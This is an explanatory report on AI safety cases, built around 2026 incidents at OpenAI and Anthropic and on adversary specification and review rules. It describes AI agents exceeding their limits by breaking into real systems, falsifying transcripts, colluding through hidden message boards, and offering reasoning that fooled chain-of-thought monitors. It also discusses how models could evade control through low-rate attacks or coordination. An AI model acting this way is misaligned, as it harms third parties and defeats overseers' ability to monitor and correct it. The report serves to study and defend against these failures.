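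A control argument usually assumes that the monitor sees what really happened, as the operators at Natanz assumed that their readings came from the centrifuges. The July agents did far less than Stuxnet. But METR notes that successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, so a search of transcripts can't rule it out. METR thought such tampering unlikely because it would have expected to find some cases between the crude tests and a perfect deception. That seems right for July, but it will offer little reassurance once models are good enough to skip the crude tests.

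The agents gave themselves away in their chain of thought, where they wrote openly about faking evidence. METR suggests they may not have learned to disguise this reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. The chain of thought served here as a second instrument, somewhat like a mechanical gauge beside a computer screen, except that the model writes the chain of thought itself.

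Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

### Warnings from May onwards

The first signs appeared during training. On 8 May, an agent needed files it couldn't reach to complete a spreadsheet, and it tried to get internet access through the package service. The attempt failed, but within a week other agents were using the service to leave one another notes. OpenAI's technical report describes what the company's staff and systems detected after that.

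| Date in 2026 | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The behaviour continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
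| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the service | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The 27 June decision is the most troubling. When the Triton malware first shut down part of a refinery, specialists wrongly blamed a mechanical fault. OpenAI's responders already had the right explanation, that agents were using an improvised message board during a hacking test, but they let the test continue. They may have expected any hacking test to set off security alarms. OpenAI says the importance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response, even after the July repairs.

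Stopping the June test might not have been enough. Some of the agents that set up the July message board came from a model that had trained while an earlier board was in use, so they may have already learned the habit. To remove that risk, OpenAI would have had to stop using the model.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* points out that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The delay would be longer if The Decoder had counted the signals from May and June.

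Another incident from May became public only in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board, and some of them posed as one of its administrators. Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, says OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. In the invented example of the leaking agent, withdrawing the agent after it was first caught lowered the expected number of leaks from 1,000 to 0.001. A developer that lets an agent keep running after catching it, as OpenAI did in June, can't claim the lower figure, however good its monitor is.

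### Explanations for what the agents did

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that led models away from their goal. It also says the models ran without the safeguards in its products. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

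The company calls the incident an outlier that came from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the contributing factors were not rare, though their combination may have been. According to METR, the benchmark's creators had estimated that 30 to 40% of its tasks might be impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's review found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased during training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. Before the incident, METR had reported that agents given hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits.

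Removing impossible tasks from tests is a sensible precaution, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do it. But it can't support a safety case for ordinary use. Customers often ask for impossible things, usually without knowing it, and a file that an agent needs may be missing, as happened in May.

OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about the agents' goal. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many had already decided that their tasks had no legitimate solution. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

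Critics of OpenAI's account raise different concerns. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. Moody thinks describing such agents as "rogue" treats software as a person and distracts from more important issues. These views are compatible, since none of the explanations above requires the agents to have had a grudge or a long-term plan, and the damage to Hugging Face didn't depend on either.

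METR's term "rogue deployment" doesn't quite fit either, since OpenAI had started these agents itself, though they acted together without its knowledge or permission. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, it found them and began shutting them down within about a day. This is consistent with METR's earlier view that agents couldn't withstand a determined response. But by then agents had been cooperating on and off for two months, and the break-in at Hugging Face was over.

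### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood's investigation is the best independent evidence about the incident. Three people carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. Their only payment was about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, which improved the findings considerably.

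OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and METR looked at almost nothing from before 7 July. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or its plans for preventing a repeat. Within these limits, METR independently confirmed that separate agents had cooperated and that some records were false. The public has only OpenAI's word for the missed warnings in May and June and for the claim that customer safeguards would have helped. Much of what OpenAI said is against its own interest, which makes its account of the warnings more believable than its account of the safeguards.

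The investigators couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They could read only a small part of the transcripts, many of which are millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

METR reports that its AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and that they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst described an agent's malicious code change without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that the analysts were lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. METR also says it couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without them, so a control argument that relies on later review of the logs is exposed to the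 same errors.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. One online commenter blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access that US investigators get after a plane crash. The comparison is partly fair. METR admits it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, which a crash investigator with legal powers doesn't have to worry about.

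### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It checked 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It later found that this search had missed some transcripts, including one that showed a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so there was no barrier for it to get past.

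| Model | What it did to real systems | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | It had tried to end its task first and couldn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database | No, and it kept describing the internet as simulated |
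| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Yes, when it concluded that the target was real |

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For most tests, it reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and only after the tests had run. The two affected organisations that it reached before its July announcement hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

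In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had arguably been reasonable to believe what it was told. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It had taken the model's statements about its beliefs at face value, and now thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and also found the models reckless.

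The change of mind came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and altered what it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop had looked like good news in July, but when Anthropic reran that transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time.

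Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another new monitor, which reads the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place.

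That weakens METR's reassurance from the spring, which relied on monitors being able to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's agents wrote plainly that they were cheating, so a monitor that read their reasoning would probably have caught them. Mythos 5 wrote down an excuse, and the monitor accepted it. The monitoring failed whether or not the model in some sense believed the excuse. A control safety case would need evidence that its monitors check a model's reasoning against the model's actions.

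The incidents also bear on the claim that safeguards work at least as well in use as in a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, and the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always said that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. But Mythos 5 had said the same thing on the real internet, so a developer can't conclude from these statements that the newer models would behave better there.

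Anthropic's automated monitors also flagged flawed training environments, some of which rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed these warnings as false alarms. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic suspects that the flawed environments contributed to the incidents, although it found no single cause.

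In some respects these cases were milder than OpenAI's. Each run involved one agent working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. METR has agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

Sealing these environments properly would probably have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need the internet. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its hacking tests (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Some created fake human identities to manipulate people. The testers had deliberately given the Anthropic model internet access, so they were relying entirely on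 the model to stay within its limits.

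## Specifying the adversary in an AI safety case

An adversary specification is a written statement of the goals, access, knowledge, skill and resources of the adversary that a safety case claims to withstand. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both faced a stronger adversary than they had planned for. OpenAI had designed its tests for agents that worked alone, and Anthropic for a model without internet access.

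Unless a safety case specifies the adversary, "secure against attack" has no definite meaning, because almost every safeguard stops some attackers but not others. For example, the claim that OpenAI's gpt-oss won't answer questions about biological threats holds against someone who simply asks, but not against someone who can retrain the model as OpenAI did.

### What a specification contains

Here is how the five parts might look for a customer who misuses a model.

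| Part | What the authors have to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The harm the adversary wants, or would cause on the way to something else | Break into a company's computers |
| Access | What the adversary can reach and influence | Prompts and uploaded files, but not the weights |
| Knowledge | What the adversary knows about the model and its safeguards | Everything that is public |
| Skill | What the adversary can do without the model's help | Can program, but has never broken into a network |
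| Resources | People, time, money and computing power | One person, a few weeks and $10,000 |

Other lists differ slightly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, where persistence means whether the attacker makes a single attempt or runs a long campaign.

For AI, how testers describe an attacker's access needs the most rethinking. Security testers usually record which network an attacker is on and which passwords they have. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that testers should also record what the attacker can influence, since a model responds to whatever text reaches it. Customers can influence prompts, insiders can influence training feedback, and suppliers can influence datasets and plugins. Recording this prevents alarmist claims about attackers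 who can change a model however they like, and makes it harder to overlook an attacker who only uses ordinary channels.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) defines adversaries only by their access, assumes that anyone with the necessary access can keep trying, and doesn't model how attackers adapt. This probably makes assessments easier to repeat. But Brown and Cox's counterexamples all depended on attackers who adapted, so a safety case also needs the other four parts.

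### The nuclear industry's design basis threat

Nuclear plants already use a document of this kind, called the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines it as a description of the "type, composition, and capabilities" of the adversary that a security system must protect against. US nuclear power plants must be able to defend against that adversary. The regulation is public, but most of the analysis behind it is not, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*.

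*National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how a government can write a design basis threat. Officials start with intelligence about real groups and drop those that couldn't or wouldn't cause an unacceptable release of radiation. They combine the rest into a few types, adjust these for policy reasons such as cost, and tailor them to the site. The guide includes a blank form with separate columns for armed and unarmed attackers. Officials fill in how many attackers there are, what software tools they have, and whether they have inside help, are willing to die, or can influence the plant's suppliers.

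Several of the guide's rules would improve AI safety cases. For example, officials may not leave an attacker out of the threat document just because the plant's existing defences would stop it, since the operator might later remove defences that the document gives no reason to keep. DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 had a similar problem, because its argument about what the model could do assumed human oversight.

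The IAEA also urges caution about excluding a highly capable attacker only because it seems to lack a motive. Officials must record why they excluded any attacker and reconsider if new information affects the reason. The December 2025 attacks in Poland illustrate the risk, because the group linked to them had no previous public record of destructive attacks on energy companies.

Officials who define a design basis threat for a nuclear plant are supposed to combine only features that could realistically occur together, rather than build a worst case from the most extreme features of different attackers. The government, rather than the plant, is mainly responsible for attackers above a chosen threshold. Anyone who leaves foreign intelligence services out of an AI safety case should likewise state who is dealing with them, or admit that nobody is.

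### RAND's attacker categories

The nearest equivalent for AI comes from RAND, a US research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attempts to steal a model into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC).

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many professional hackers |
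| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies and also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each category has a matching security level, so a system at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop an OC3 operation. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. The categories describe an opponent, as the levels in IEC 62443 do, but RAND gives numbers where IEC 62443 uses words like "moderate".

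Insiders don't fit this scale well. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and expertise than a criminal gang but starts with access that the gang might need months to get. RAND puts both in OC3 because they cost about as much to defend against, although the defences differ. A developer can therefore reach SL2 without planning for attacks by its own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

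RAND's assessments are most uncertain for the top categories, OC4 and OC5, where its experts agreed much less than they did about weak attackers. RAND also says its assessments may be too low, because many state attacks never become public and states reuse their tools. An attack that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to develop may cost a state very little extra.

RAND's 2026 update keeps the five categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the theft of research ideas, which are harder to secure than weights because people carry them in their heads. It treats security as a question of what it would take to protect a particular asset against a particular adversary. A government decides which adversary a nuclear plant must be protected against, but the paper leaves that choice to the developer, which has to pay for the protection.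 The paper also found that experts considered some routes, such as exposed passwords, feasible even for OC1 attackers. Safety case authors who concentrate on sophisticated attackers may miss these routes.

Other documents extend the levels beyond theft. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes matching levels of protection against people who tamper with a model, for example to give it a secret loyalty. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat" in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, but their draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models.

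AI may also move attackers between categories. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the US think tank IFP, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. RAND's definitions can accommodate this because they compare an operation with what a given number of people could do. RAND's examples will become outdated sooner, since a hobbyist who spends $1,000 on a good enough model may no longer belong in OC1.

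### STPA-Sec

A description of the attacker doesn't show what that attacker could do to a particular system. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed STPA-Sec, a method that starts with the system instead. It adapts system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety method, to security.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then look for unsafe control actions and ask what could cause each one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies these stages to AI, where the controllers may be people, teams, programs or AI agents.

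Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, gives the example of an unsafe control action in which an aircraft's automatic brakes don't engage on landing. This could happen if the controller's data wrongly indicate that the aircraft is still in the air, perhaps because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway instead of turning. Ordinary safety analysis covers causes like this. To cover security, the analyst also asks whether somebody could falsify or block the same data.

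Leveson argues that intent matters little for preventing losses. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected the centrifuges at Natanz whether the dangerous command came from a mistake or from malware. This is right for safeguards that the attacker can't reach, but not for Bandur and colleagues' example of a coffee cup lid, which prevents spills until somebody who knows how it works damages it. Analysts need an adversary specification to know which safeguards the attacker can't reach.

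In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four ways. Here they are for the decision to stop a hacking test, with OpenAI's experience in 2026 as the example.

| How the action can be unsafe | For stopping a test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The test continues despite a warning | On 27 June, staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| Somebody takes it when it isn't needed | Staff stop a harmless test and may trust the alarm less next time | No public example |
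| It comes at the wrong time | Staff stop the test too late | OpenAI stopped its tests on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The test resumes before staff understand the problem | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day |

For each row, the analyst looks for accidental and deliberate causes. Staff who expect hacking tests to set off alarms may mistakenly dismiss a real alarm. A model could deliberately cause them to dismiss it by falsifying its transcripts. Timing is especially difficult because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. The same paper notes that a system may become hazardous even if every AI in it works exactly as trained.

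*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a rule that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. The rule is sensible, but a developer can follow it only if it knows those capabilities, and sandbagging would make them look lower than they are.

The method can also produce parts of a safety case. *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS* (Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu, 2025) combines STPA-Sec with a list of threat types and mathematical checks on a model of the system. The software, demonstrated on a railway control system, finds sequences of attack steps that would make the system unsafe and then drafts the matching pieces of a safety case. Doing this would be harder for an AI company, where much of the control consists of staff reading alerts and deciding what to do.

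### Five adversaries

An AI safety case should consider at least five adversaries. The authors can leave some of them out, but they should do so openly.

| Adversary | Access | Possible goal | What authors may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misusing customer | Prompts, files and the product's tools | Help with a crime | Customers can try many times and tell one another what worked |
| A thief of model weights | The whole model, on the thief's own computers | Use without restrictions | The developer's filters and monitors are gone |
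| A corrupter of training data | Material that the developer trains on | A model that misbehaves when it suits the corrupter | The corruption comes before the tests and may affect their results |
| An insider | The systems and test plans that the job requires | Money or revenge | The insider may have help from outside |
| The model | Its tools, files and permissions | Whatever its training led it to pursue | Many copies may act together |

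RAND designed its categories for theft, so they suit thieves best. They are less useful for adversaries who corrupt training data, who may never need to break into anything. Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to hardware components, since a supplier can tamper with either. Their draft requires developers to isolate and screen such data, but they concede that reliable detection is still an unsolved research problem. Nobody currently knows how to support a safety case's claim to withstand a skilled corrupter.

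The model's access depends mostly on the developer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls the relevant resources "affordances", which include internet access, the ability to run code and the ability to prompt other AI systems. A model that writes persuasively can't persuade anyone by email if it has no way to send one, but it might persuade a poorly informed user to give it more access. The specification should therefore record both the model's current permissions and who can extend them.

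The adversaries may also cooperate. The IAEA tells governments to consider insiders who collude with outsiders, and outsiders who take a job at a plant to become insiders. A developer that considers its five adversaries only one at a time repeats the mistake of testing agents one at a time.

### How the model differs from the other four

Much of the evidence in a model's safety case comes from the model itself, including its test answers, its written reasoning and often the transcripts of its actions. Nuclear regulators don't have this problem because they don't assess armed gangs by testing them.

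An adversarial model may know a lot about the safeguards against it, as Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* explains. Its training data may include news reports and published papers about its developer's safety measures. It may also be taught about the developer's internal software so that it can do its job. And it may notice some safeguards in use, such as another model sometimes replacing its actions.

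The model may have written some of the safeguards too. The SL5 draft is intended mainly for a company whose models do nearly all of its AI research, and such a company would probably have them write monitoring software and build test environments. METR has already relied on one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to read transcripts of the attack. A specification should list the safeguards that the model or an earlier version of it wrote, as well as those it reviews or can edit.

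Each new version of a model is in effect a new adversary. The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, which is far too slow for AI. Even within one generation, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of DeepMind's stealth tests. The specification should therefore name the exact version it covers.

A model's resources are hard to state because it can run as many copies. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a shared message board over six days, or at most about 20 years of agent time. On RAND's scale, that falls between an OC3 operation, which takes a few years of work, and an OC4 operation, which takes 100. The comparison is very rough, because an agent-day is not equivalent to a person-day and many of the agents got in one another's way. But if a specification lists only "the model", it omits the number of copies, which can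 change the result enormously.

Copies might also coordinate without exchanging messages, if each one picks the option it expects the others to pick. Redwood Research is very unsure how well models as smart as top human experts would do this. Another worrying ability on its list is attacking at a very low, deliberately chosen rate. A model that attacked in one task in 10,000 would have about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test tasks without attacking once. At the same rate, it would attack about 100 times in a million real tasks.

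### Assuming the worst or estimating the odds

A safety case must also either assume that the model is hostile or estimate how likely that is. In its studies of control, Redwood Research has often assumed that the model is always trying to defeat the safeguards, knows exactly what they are, plans without leaving readable traces and coordinates all its copies. But the researchers don't assume that it carries out its plans perfectly. They measure how often an attacking model built by a red team succeeds.

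A safeguard that holds against this adversary should also hold against weaker ones. The assumption also spares developers some measurements that nobody knows how to make well. For example, training a model to do its best on a test of coordination might teach it to coordinate. And if developers could argue that their model lacks some of these abilities, they could pick whichever weak experiments supported that claim. Redwood Research compares its approach to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a code should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key.

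The same post nevertheless argues that most of the risk lies outside situations where all these assumptions hold. The first dangerous models may be less competent and less consistent than the assumptions imply. Its author thinks that roughly half of control research should still make the worst-case assumptions, but had become less enthusiastic about them over the previous year, largely because AI companies seemed unlikely to publish safety cases that met this standard.

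An example with invented numbers shows what a developer could miss. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is hostile and highly competent, in which case it gets past the safeguards with probability 5%. There is also a 50% chance that it misbehaves in a clumsier way, in which case it gets past them with probability 1%. The total risk is:

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.6%

The safeguards work five times better against the clumsy model, but the clumsy model still accounts for five-sixths of the risk. Suppose the developer can make only one improvement. It could halve the competent model's chance of success or have a second copy of the model check the first copy's work. The second copy is useless if the two collude, but it catches 90% of the clumsy model's successes.

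| Improvement | Risk from the competent model | Risk from the clumsy model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Halve the competent model's success | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| Add a second copy as a monitor | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

A worst-case evaluation would give the second copy no credit. Redwood Research lists this kind of monitoring among the techniques that need few resources and that its own method undervalues. It also found that the method could become absurd. In one study, the researchers needed specialised computer chips to calculate the best rate of attack, which a model could hardly have worked out unaided.

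Nobody knows how to estimate the 2% and 50% odds. Developers would have to infer them from the behaviour of models that may recognise when they are being tested, and the figures could change with the next version. If the true chance of a hostile, competent model were 40%, the original risk would be 2.5%, and halving that model's chance of success would be the better choice.

The July incident somewhat supports the view that worst-case assumptions miss much of the risk. OpenAI's agents didn't need to be hostile or especially stealthy to break into another company. But safeguards that could stop a hostile model with many cooperating copies would probably have stopped these agents too.

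A reasonable compromise is to measure the model's skill at carrying out attacks and assume the worst about whatever nobody can measure well, such as its knowledge of the safeguards and its ability to coordinate. Safety case writers can then report how often the safeguards hold if the model is hostile, and give any estimate of the chance of hostility separately, much as METR assessed motive apart from means and opportunity. They should also credit safeguards that are easy to implement but work only against less skilled models, without counting them in the worst-case figure.

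### Rewriting an inability claim

Take an imaginary small model whose developer claims:

> The model cannot cause a serious power cut.

This claim names no adversary, so it is unclear what evidence would support it. Here is a version with a specification:

> Version 1.0 of the model, with the tools that customers get, would not enable either of two adversaries to cut off power to more than 10,000 homes. The first is a customer who is a capable professional hacker, works alone for several weeks, has $10,000 and knows everything public about the model. The second is the model itself, trying as hard as it can and running as up to 100 copies that share files and know about the tests. The claim does not cover people who steal the weights or corrupt the training data, or the developer's staff.

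The customer's skill and resources come from RAND's OC2. The developer has five pieces of evidence, and most of them no longer suffice.

| Evidence | Against the customer | Against the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed all 50 tasks in a standard hacking test | **No longer suffices.** A professional might get more out of it | **No longer suffices.** It may not have tried |
| It refused 98% of requests for help with hacking | **No longer suffices.** The customer can ask again | **No longer suffices.** Refusing shows unwillingness, not inability |
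| Thirty amateurs did no better with the model than without it | **No longer suffices.** The customer is a professional | **No longer suffices.** Nobody tested what the model could do by itself |
| Version 0.9 failed much easier tasks | **No longer suffices.** The claim is about version 1.0 | **No longer suffices.** The claim is about version 1.0 |
| A skilled team spent three months retraining version 1.0 to hack, and it still failed easy tasks | **Suffices**, if the tasks really are easier than the attack | **Suffices for one copy** on the same condition, but not for 100 |

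The refusal rate looked impressive only because the original claim didn't account for repeated attempts. If each answer were independent, a customer who asked 100 times would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting at least one useful answer.

The retraining result still holds because the team had more time and access than the customer has. The retraining also makes sandbagging less likely, though it doesn't rule it out. To cover the rest of the claim, the developer would have to either test 100 copies working together or limit customers and staff to one copy at a time. If it chose the limit, it would need evidence that the limit holds, and that part of the case would become a control argument.

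A safety case that excludes attackers who steal the weights needs a separate claim about how well the developer protects the weights, because a thief can retrain the model without any of the developer's restrictions. If that protection reaches only SL2, the safety case doesn't cover a criminal group in OC3, which could have ten professionals and up to a million dollars.

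## Reviewing and withdrawing a safety argument when an assumption fails

An argument that a bridge can carry its traffic stays valid until the bridge wears out, the traffic changes or somebody alters the structure. But an argument that a system can withstand an adversary may expire even if the system stays the same, because attackers learn, get better tools and tell one another what worked. For example, nobody had altered the Symbiq infusion pump when the FDA advised hospitals to stop using it, but a researcher had found out something new about it.

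Expiry can be gradual. The developer of the imaginary small model in the previous section claims that a professional hacker with $10,000 can't use it to cause a large power cut. Suppose the cheapest such attack would cost $80,000 today, and that better tools halve the cost every eight months. The claim becomes false after:

8 × log₂(80,000 / 10,000) = 24 months

A yearly review would probably catch this. But if somebody released a ready-made tool in the third month, the cost could drop below $10,000 overnight, and the developer would keep making a false claim until the next review. So somebody also has to watch for signs between reviews that an assumption has failed. This is partly why section 524B requires manufacturers of connected medical devices to plan for weaknesses that emerge after sale.

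### A warning sign, an owner and a required action

One way to organise this is to give each assumption a warning sign, an owner and an action. The warning sign is an observation that would show the assumption has failed or soon will. The owner is a named person who watches for that sign and has the authority to respond. The company decides in advance what action the owner must take if the sign appears. The example below shows how this might look for a company that tests whether its agents can hack.

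| Assumption | Warning sign | Owner | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | A test machine connects to an outside address | Head of infrastructure security | Stop every run on the same network |
| Each agent works alone | One agent reads a message that another left | Head of the testing team | Stop all runs of that model until a red team has tested cooperating agents |
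| Testers got close to the model's best | An outsider gets a much higher score from the same model | Head of evaluations | Treat the model as capable until staff have repeated the tests |
| The monitor reads every action | The logs contain an action the monitor never saw | Head of monitoring | Stop the affected runs and search the unread actions |

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff learned that agents in a hacking test were using a message board, but they let the test continue. Apparently nobody had decided beforehand that such a discovery would require stopping the test.

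That decision is much harder to make with a release date approaching. Months before the agents escaped, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't doing enough about security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

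The response also has to match the strength of the warning sign. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, or three a day. If every false alarm stopped all training, staff would soon start ignoring the monitor. The company could act on every alarm if it stopped only the agent concerned.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI published some rules of this kind in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

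Most earlier AI safety cases were about releasing a finished model, which would not have covered the research model that escaped in July.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the guidelines in detail. The safety case has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. OpenAI also has to store transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. This doesn't ensure that the transcripts are accurate, because an agent could still produce a false output before the system stores it.

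After the training team writes its safety case, someone outside the team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent. The training team has to respond. This works better for a worried employee than emailing executives, who can ignore the message. But the dissenter needs enough time and access to find the flaws, and must not suffer for finding them.

Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If each independently had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, there would be an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one would spot it. But they read the same documents and work for the same company, so they may well all miss the same flaw. For the leaders responsible for a run, performance reviews also cover its safety case,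 which gives them a reason to take the case seriously, though they presumably also get credit when the run produces a better model.

If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. This rule would not have stopped the June test, because on-call staff did respond to the alert. A rule announced a month earlier in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) handles that case better. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June the responders had already established that the alarm was real. OpenAI needs both rules because staff may miss an alert or respond to it badly.

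OpenAI must also have a plan to pause all related runs immediately if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. This rule deals most directly with arguments that become invalid while the system stays the same. Deciding which runs are related is difficult. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another guideline is that the company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. This should help identify related runs. The agents' habit of using message boards, for example, may have carried over from earlier training.

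### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI published the guidelines during its second pause and was still putting them into practice, so neither pause was a test of them. The pauses do show how the company withdrew from work it had previously considered safe.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that the upcoming Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking | A research model got limited internet access |
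| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October |
| Main changes | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Training without internet access |

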